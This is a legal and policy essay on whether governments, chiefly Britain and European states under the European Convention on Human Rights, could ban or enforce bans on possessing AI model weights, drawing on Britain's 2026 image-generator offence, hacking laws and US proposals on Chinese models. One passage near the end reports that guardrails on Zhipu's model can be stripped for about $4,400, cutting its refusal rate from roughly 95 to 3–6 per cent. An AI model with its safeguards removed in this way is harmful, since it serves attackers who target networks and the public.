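A European court would probably accept that a scanning program interferes with people's private lives and ask whether the government had a good enough reason. It would likely spend little time on whether the program carries out a search or whether weights are speech. The rules come from the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union. People who lose in their national courts can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

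### How the Convention tests a restriction

Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, the home and correspondence. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information. A government may interfere with either right if:

1. it acts under a law clear enough for people to foresee its effects ("prescribed by law");
2. it pursues a legitimate aim that the article lists, such as public safety or preventing crime; and
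3. the interference is "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to the aim.

Most cases depend on the third condition, and a speaker can show that Article 10 applies and still lose. *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) concerned the London publisher of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, which gave children frank advice about sex and drugs. The court said that Article 10 covers even ideas that offend, shock or disturb, but it found that Britain was entitled to convict him of an obscenity offence. It left national authorities a "margin of appreciation", or some room to judge what their own country needs.

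The first question, whether a law burdens speech at all, matters much more in the United States, because the answer largely determines how strong the government's reason must be.

The Strasbourg court has also applied the right to receive information to equipment. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), Autronic, which sold satellite dishes, wanted to demonstrate one at a trade fair by showing Soviet television. Swiss officials refused permission because the Soviet Union hadn't consented. They argued that Autronic cared only about selling dishes, not about the programmes. The court ruled for Autronic, reasoning that any restriction on the means of receiving information interferes with the right to receive it.

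A model's owner could argue that weights, like a dish, are a means of receiving information. The comparison is imperfect because a dish receives a programme that somebody made, while a model generates its answers on the owner's laptop. But the argument would matter less to this owner than to an American, because the government can still justify the ban if the argument succeeds, and Article 8 still applies when the police search a home for the file if it fails.

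British judges apply a more detailed version of the proportionality test. The UK Supreme Court set it out in *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury* (2013), in which it overturned an order cutting an Iranian bank off from Britain's financial markets. A court asks:

1. whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right;
2. whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim;
3. whether a less intrusive measure could have achieved it without unacceptable compromise; and
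4. whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the rights of the people it affects and the interests of the community.

A British court can't strike down an Act of Parliament that fails this test. It must interpret the Act as compatible with the Convention if possible. Otherwise, it can only declare the Act incompatible, which leaves it in force until Parliament changes it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can void a statute.

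### Britain's ban on image-generators

Britain has passed the closest thing to a national ban on possessing AI models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers "CSA image-generators" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse). It makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". Weights are plainly information in electronic form, so a court won't have to decide whether they are code or data.

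The definition would also cover an add-on that is useless without a larger model. One example is a low-rank adaptation model (LoRA), a small file of extra weights that changes how a general image model behaves. IWF (2026), a report by a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, discusses LoRAs as one way of generating these images. Someone who kept only the LoRA would still be guilty if its maker had trained it to generate abuse images.

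The offence depends on why somebody made or adapted the file, so an ordinary image model falls outside it even if a user could misuse it. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse images, for instance by training them on existing abuse material or pictures of a particular child, and will not criminalise AI developers. One anonymous webpage linked to such models in the likeness of 128 named victims. The offence's exact scope is somewhat unclear because the Act doesn't say that producing abuse images must be the model's only or main purpose.

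The mental element is harder on the accused than the American rule in *Staples*. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the owner planned to make an image or knew what the model was for. The owner has a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect that it was an image-generator. If a similar rule applied to a ban on the general-purpose model hidden in the teacher's summarising app, an update notice she hadn't bothered to read might give her cause to suspect that the model was there. In America, mere carelessness would not make her guilty. English judges can soften such rules, as the House of Lords did in a 2001 drugs case. It read a requirement to "prove" ignorance as a requirement to produce some evidence of it, because the Convention also protects the presumption of innocence.

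Another defence in the Act covers anyone who received the generator without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Others cover criminal investigations and the work of the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online safety regulator. A hosting company is not guilty if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removed the file promptly once it found out. Developers who want to check whether their own models can produce abuse images need separate permission. Ministers will be able to authorise AI companies and charities to run such tests, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

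The maximum penalty is five years in prison, and anyone sentenced to at least 12 months goes on the sex offenders register. The offence also covers acts by British citizens abroad. It will take effect only when ministers set a start date under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. In late August 2026, the Act's official online text still marked the section as "prospective", meaning not in force, and no start date is known as of early December.

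When ministers announced the plan, the Home Office said Britain would be the first country to ban possession of such tools, according to the BBC's *AI-generated child sex abuse images targeted with new laws*. The US state of Tennessee then banned possession before Britain did.

A British defendant couldn't expect the help that *Stanley v. Georgia* gave Steven Anderegg. Gullon-Scott (2026) points out in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the constitutional framework behind the *Anderegg* ruling has no real counterpart in the United Kingdom. Britain already punishes people for keeping AI-generated abuse images at home. Article 8 gives the home special weight, but a government's reasons can outweigh it, and protecting children, the reason that prevailed in *Osborne*, is among the strongest.

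Parliament went less far with tools that fake intimate pictures of people. The offence in *Purported intimate image generators* covers making, adapting and supplying them, but does not mention possession. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the offence in October. Police have less reason to pursue someone who only keeps such a tool at home than someone who sells it to thousands of users.

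The European Union is updating its directive on child sexual abuse. In June 2025 the European Parliament asked for a criminal offence covering AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for abuse offences. It reached a deal with the member states' governments on 22 June 2026, and the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) announced that the updated directive would criminalise "new technological offences". Such a deal still needs formal votes, and a directive creates no crimes until member states write the offences into their own law. The details may differ between countries, including how much an owner has to know.

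### Hacking tools and terrorist manuals

European legislatures faced a similar problem with hacking software twenty years ago. A program that searches a network for weaknesses is as useful to an intruder as to an engineer hired by the network's owner to test it. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention therefore covered only tools designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, required proof of criminal intent, and excluded authorised testing. It also let countries choose not to criminalise possession.

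Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to obtain an "article" intending to use it for a hacking offence. An article includes any program or data held in electronic form, so the section can already apply to model weights. Someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital's computers commits the offence before attacking anything. The section doesn't cover downloading the same model to write stories, or simply keeping it.

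The section is harsher on suppliers, who commit an offence if they supply an article believing it is likely to help someone commit a hacking offence. Read literally, this could cover a company that publishes a general-purpose model knowing that a stranger will probably misuse it. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a tool is widely used for legitimate purposes, but this protects suppliers less than a clear limit in the statute would.

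Section 202c of the German Criminal Code sets a maximum sentence of two years for preparing to steal data by obtaining or distributing computer programs whose purpose is to commit that crime. After the law took effect in 2007, the head of a security company, a university lecturer and a computer user complained to the Constitutional Court that it could criminalize people who test networks for a living.

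In May 2009 the court refused to hear their complaints because, on its reading of the law, they did not risk prosecution. The court said the law doesn't cover a program merely because it is useful for crime. Someone must have developed or altered the program intending it to be used for crime, and there must be outward evidence of that intention, such as the program's design or its seller's advertising. Even someone who obtains actual malware commits no offence if he wants it for an authorised test, because he isn't preparing a crime.

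On this reading, section 202c would not cover a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking. It might not cover a model built for hacking either, because the section refers to "computer programs", and a defence lawyer could argue that a file of weights is only the data that a program uses.

Britain takes a much tougher approach to terrorist manuals. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, a person can get up to 15 years in prison for possessing information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, unless he has a reasonable excuse. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled on the case of a mentally ill prisoner who had collected such material to annoy his guards. It held that prosecutors had to show he knew what kind of information he had, but not that he meant to help terrorists, and that annoying the guards was not a reasonable excuse. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights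 dismissed a complaint about a section 58 conviction as plainly unfounded.

So the Convention doesn't require every possession offence to depend on a criminal purpose. A government that wanted to ban dangerous weights would find section 58 a more useful precedent than the hacking laws. But British judges have excluded everyday items such as train timetables from section 58, confining it to information that gives practical help to terrorists and by its nature calls for an explanation. A model trained to plan bombings easily fits that description, but a general model that can answer some chemistry questions, along with questions on many unrelated subjects, fits it less easily.

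### What police may do with a device

Ben, who refused to unlock the laptop where he kept Heron, would be in more trouble in Britain than in America. Police normally need a warrant to search a home, but once they lawfully have a device, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets them seek an order to disclose its password. Refusing to comply is punishable by up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

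Britain's border officers also have a device scanner much like the one a possession ban might require. It compares a device's contents with a police database of known abuse images in about 15 seconds and alerts the officer to a match without displaying or downloading anything, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70 per cent yielded useful intelligence. The scanner can't find an image that isn't in the database, and it would also miss a retrained model.

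The Act lets officers make a traveller unlock a device for this scan only if they reasonably suspect that it holds abuse material. An officer can arrest someone who refuses without a good reason and seize the device for a full examination. Parliament did not authorise officers to scan everyone's devices, either at the border or at home.

In October 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union set rules for ordinary police searches of phones. Austrian customs officers had found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel addressed to a man, and police had seized his phone and tried to unlock it without asking a judge. The court held that police may search phones even over fairly minor crimes, but the search must be proportionate, and a court or independent body must normally approve it first. A possession ban could therefore lead to laptop searches even if the maximum sentence were low.

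Germany has stricter rules for secret searches. In February 2008 its Constitutional Court struck down a law that let an intelligence agency in North Rhine-Westphalia secretly break into people's computers. The judges recognised a new constitutional right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, because someone with access to a personal computer can learn almost everything about its owner. The state may secretly break into a computer only when facts point to a concrete danger to something exceptionally important, such as a person's life or the existence of the state, and normally only with a judge's approval. Mere suspicion that somebody has a banned file would fall well short of that standard.

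The court returned to the subject in June 2025, this time for criminal investigations. German police may install spyware on a suspect's phone to read messages before the phone encrypts them. The court held that they may not do this for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less, because the intrusion is too severe. Police therefore may not use spyware to investigate a section 202c offence. The court also found a formal defect in the law that lets police search a whole device with spyware, but left that power in force until the legislature corrects the defect. A ban with a maximum sentence of five years, like the British one, would exceed the three-year limit, but the legislature would still have to add the offence to the list of crimes serious enough for spyware.

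### Encrypted messages and the scanning dispute

People can send weights over encrypted services as well as on memory sticks. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company that carries it can't check for banned files. In 2017 Russia's security service ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram refused, saying it couldn't do this without creating a weakness that would affect all its users. Anton Podchasov, one of the six, took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights.

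In *Podchasov v. Russia* (February 2024), the court unanimously found a violation of Article 8. It accepted that weakening encryption for a few suspects would weaken it for everyone, and held that legally requiring companies to do this was disproportionate. It also objected to Russia's requirement that companies store everyone's messages for the security services. The ruling doesn't stop police from seizing a suspect's device and reading what is on it.

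Since May 2022, the European Union has been debating a European Commission proposal to make companies scan private messages, including encrypted ones, for child abuse material. Critics call the plan Chat Control. In 2023 the legal advisers to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, warned that general scanning orders might violate the core of the right to privacy.

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by late 2026 the negotiators had provisionally dropped end-to-end encrypted content from the proposal. According to Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, the Council wants to let companies scan all their users voluntarily, while the Parliament wants to require them to scan, but only suspects. The sixth round of high-level talks ended in September without agreement on private chats,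 Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* for the German news site netzpolitik.org. In late November the Parliament was still insisting on a judge's permission, and governments were apparently considering bypassing its negotiators, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. The next round is due on 8 December.

The EU has extended a temporary regulation that lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Neither this regulation nor the proposal concerns model weights. If governments can't agree to make companies search everyone's messages for child abuse material, they will probably find it even harder to agree on searching everyone's laptops for language models.

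*S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008) would also count against a national scan. In that case, the Strasbourg court condemned England's "blanket and indiscriminate" storage of DNA and fingerprints from people who had not been convicted. The sniffer-dog argument would help the government less than in America, because the court would still ask whether scanning millions of innocent people was proportionate. However, in 2021 the court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to find security threats, if there are strong independent safeguards. A temporary scan for an exceptionally dangerous model might therefore have some chance of being upheld.

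### Two bans compared

Suppose Parliament makes it a crime to possess a copy of Heron. Tests show that Heron can break into a typical hospital's network. About 100,000 people in Britain have a copy, mostly for writing, translating and programming, and 50 of them use it to attack computers. Parliament also bans Shrike, a version of Heron that a criminal gang has retrained solely to run ransomware attacks.

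Both bans pursue an important aim and are rationally connected to it, since each would take a dangerous tool away from some criminals. The connection is weaker for Heron if people can legally download another model that is just as good at hacking. Attackers abroad would keep their copies under either ban.

The bans on Heron and Shrike differ most in whether a less intrusive measure would work. Parliament could forbid websites to offer Heron and rely on section 3A, which already punishes people who obtain it in order to hack. The government would reply that 100,000 copies are already in circulation, and that police usually learn of a hacker's intention only after the attack. That reply is fair, though weaker for ransomware than it would be for a pandemic. A narrower law on Shrike would protect hardly any lawful use except security research, which an exemption like the one for testing image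 generators would cover.

The balance also looks different for the two bans. The Heron ban criminalises about 2,000 harmless owners for every attacker and exposes them all to searches of laptops that hold their letters and photographs. Few people found with Shrike will have an innocent explanation. A British court would therefore probably uphold the Shrike ban and, on these facts, find the Heron ban disproportionate.

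The government has two good precedents for a broader ban. In 1997 Britain outlawed nearly all private handguns after a gunman killed sixteen children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, although most handgun owners had never hurt anyone. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed a gun dealer's complaint about the ban. But banning handguns does not restrict what people can read or write, and the state paid owners for the guns they surrendered.

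The other precedent is *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), in which the court upheld a blanket ban on political advertising on television by nine votes to eight. The majority said the main issue for such general measures is whether the legislature stayed within its margin of appreciation, not whether it could have written a less restrictive law. It counted Parliament's careful examination of the alternatives in Britain's favor. A ban on Heron would therefore have a much better chance in Strasbourg if Parliament first held hearings, published the model's test results and explained why narrower laws would fail.

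## What a ban could enforce without searching homes

Even if a ban survived every court challenge, a government enforcing it would need evidence of who has the weights. It could collect much of that evidence without searching anyone's laptop, because companies store, run or pass on most of the copies in use.

### Who is visible from outside

A ban would be easiest to enforce against model hosts, websites such as Hugging Face where developers post weights for anyone to download. Their catalogues are public, so an official can search for a banned model and check its hash. There are few large hosts, and an order to remove a model can take effect the same day. The official would still miss renamed or altered copies and private collections, and foreign sites could ignore the order.

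Cloud providers rent out computers and know who is paying for which machines, and for how long. Many also sell access to open-weight models and advertise which ones they offer. They don't normally look at what customers run on a rented machine, so someone who uploads Heron under another name could go unnoticed. The largest models are harder to hide because most people have to rent the hardware to run them. A 500-gigabyte model needs something like eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Heron, at 35 gigabytes, runs on a well-equipped laptop, so its owner doesn't need a cloud provider.

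A company that uses a model produces invoices and engineering documents, and its employees might report it. It also has less power than Ben to refuse questions, because a corporation has no Fifth Amendment right to withhold its records. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), when two House committees investigated DoorDash in 2026, the company said it had put 25 families of Chinese models to non-trivial use, meaning at least $5,000 in computing costs. A company's customers may know much less. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an outside developer worked it out.

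Police can use IP addresses to trace people who share weights on a peer-to-peer network, but they can't see files that friends exchange on memory sticks.

Private holders are the hardest to find. The state learns about them only if they leave a trace, such as an online backup, a forum post or a download record, which police can often get without a warrant.

### The proposals of 2026

American officials spent much of 2026 discussing limits on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that the success of Moonshot's latest Kimi model had revived administration efforts to restrict such models. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, an export blacklist. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency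 panel had approved listing DeepSeek, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Listing the laboratories seems unlikely to stop Americans from downloading their published weights, although a source told Axios that it would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. Aaj News' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* explains that the list stops American companies from sending goods, software and technology to a listed firm without a licence. A download goes in the other direction. The Chinese developer Zhipu is already on the list, and anyone can still download its newest model.

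Masnick recounts that in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign developers who stole from American companies through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Sanctions could forbid Americans to deal with a laboratory, subject to the exemption for informational materials, but someone who already has the weights doesn't need to deal with the laboratory again. By October, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

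Much of the industry objected to restrictions before the government had adopted any. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories included Hugging Face, which hosts models, and Microsoft, a cloud provider. A ban would affect both almost immediately. The signatories accepted that modified copies are difficult to trace, but argued that network defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not signed.

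Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. In a company statement, he argued that barring American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He called instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

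Critics of closed-model companies, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, say extra scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in such scrutiny because it sells access to closed models, but Amodei's point about businesses is still correct. His testing proposal would work like a licensing scheme for publication if officials could block models that failed, but it is not a ban and would not affect copies people already had.

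The measures that followed were narrower. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek off their systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). In November officials were considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The plan was meant to discourage their use without forbidding it.

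Two days after that story, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It found that American companies were already using Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was "hard to track". A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without telling anyone where it came from. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading host, according to Bot Mutiny, but a download count doesn't show who is still running a model or why.

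Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairs' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want an "AI bill of materials" listing a product's AI components. These rules could be fairly easy to enforce, because the government can require contractors to declare what they use as a condition of payment. The rules could also cover the tools that suppliers use. Senator Cotton's office complained in a letter that major defence contractors write military software with Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Kimi.

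The chairs also want the government to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. If that produced a cheap American model of similar quality, many companies would switch to it without a ban.

None of these proposals would punish a private person for keeping weights. An engineer at a defence company could obey every rule the chairs recommend and still run DeepSeek on her own laptop in the evening. Senator Hawley's earlier bill might cover a new download from China, but it doesn't make keeping a copy an offence.

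### What the police learn in child abuse cases

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, argued in June 2026 that a government could end corporate use and hosting of open-weight models even though private copies would survive. The closest existing possession crime, keeping child abuse images, suggests he is right.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 20.5 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2024, nearly all of them from technology companies. That year, American task forces on internet crimes against children carried out about 203,000 investigations and made more than 12,600 arrests. Federal courts sentence roughly 1,400 people a year for possessing, receiving or distributing child sexual abuse images.

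These totals show how heavily the police depend on companies for leads, but they can't be used to calculate a conviction rate. Most of the reports concern users in other countries, several can relate to one person, and the task forces also investigate crimes such as grooming. States also prosecute many of the cases.

The differences between companies show this even more clearly. In 2023 Google made about 1.5 million reports and Apple made 267, probably because Google checks much more of what its users upload, while Apple doesn't scan the photographs its customers store in its cloud. Differences in how their customers behave are surely too small to explain the gap.

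Many of the court cases also began with a company's scan or with file sharing. Software at AOL or Google flagged the files in *Ackerman*, *Wilson*, *Maher* and *Lowers*, and police found Ganoe's and Borowy's files on LimeWire. This is weaker evidence than the totals, because cases about hash matching begin with a match. *Crist*, however, began after Robert Crist fell behind on his rent and his computer ended up with an acquaintance of a man clearing out the house. The acquaintance opened some of the files and called the police.

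Someone who keeps Heron on an offline laptop would supply few of these leads:

| How an abuse-image case can start | Whether an offline copy of Heron would supply the lead |
|---|---|
| A company scans an uploaded file | Only if the owner backs up Heron online |
| Police find the file on a peer-to-peer network | Only while the owner is downloading or sharing it |
| Police trace visitors to an illegal site | Only if the owner got Heron from such a site |
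| A victim complains | Only if the owner uses Heron to harm someone |
| Someone with access to the computer reports it | Yes |
| Police search the computer for another reason | Yes, if they recognise the file and may lawfully examine it |

The last two leads would probably be rarer for weights than for abuse images. Anyone who finds a photograph of a child being abused knows what it is and has a strong reason to call the police. Ben's flatmate saw a program writing a ghost story, and most people in her position would not have found that suspicious.

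Weights might at first be easier to police in one respect, because people who run models at home like to discuss them on public forums. Most would quickly stop after a ban, and those who continued would mostly be careless or unaware of the law.

A ban is much easier to enforce against companies. Officials can ask a company which models it runs, make an executive sign the answer, and punish a false one. A company that uses a banned model to save money will usually stop if the fine is larger than the saving. Any engineer who knows about the model could also report it, while Ben can keep his copy secret by telling no one.

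### If the dangerous user is a private one

This kind of enforcement would work best against users who pose little danger, such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models in a customer-service assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. It would have little effect on a criminal gang, which has no federal contracts to lose and won't fill in a disclosure form.

The House report contains some good evidence for this objection. Hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026. Citing public reports, the chairs wrote that the attacker had used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A private person can also afford to remove a model's guardrails. The chairs put the cost for Zhipu's newest model at about $4,400. According to Bot Mutiny, removing them cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from roughly 95 per cent to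 between 3 and 6 per cent.

Defenders of a hosting ban can reply that it would still reduce the number of people able to use a dangerous model. Suppose 100,000 people use Heron, 90,000 of them through a hosted service or an employer, and 50 of the 100,000 want to attack computer networks. If the attackers were spread evenly among the users, ending hosting and corporate use would leave five of the 50 with access.

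They probably wouldn't be spread evenly, because people planning a crime have more reason to keep a private copy. If 30 of the 50 attackers did so, the ban would cut the number of attackers by 40 per cent and lawful use by about 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a ban enforced mainly against companies could realistically reduce lawful use by a much larger percentage than it reduces the number of attackers.

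Cutting the number of possible attackers by 40 per cent, from 50 to 30, could still be worthwhile even if some copies survive. However, the 20 who give up are likely to be the least skilled, so the danger would fall by less than 40 per cent. The ban would also take Heron away from hospital security teams that use it to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The July letter's signatories think losing those defenders would matter more than reducing the number of attackers, at least for hacking. Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders, particularly in biology, where an attacker might make a virus much faster than a government could produce and distribute a vaccine.

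A hosting ban works better against models that are too large to run at home. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints, and rented hardware is a plausible one. If cloud providers had to check what customers ran on their largest machines, an attacker who needed eight data-centre chips would have to deceive a provider, find one abroad that didn't check, or buy the chips. These checks would not stop someone with Heron on a laptop, and they would become less effective as hardware became cheaper or smaller models became equally capable.
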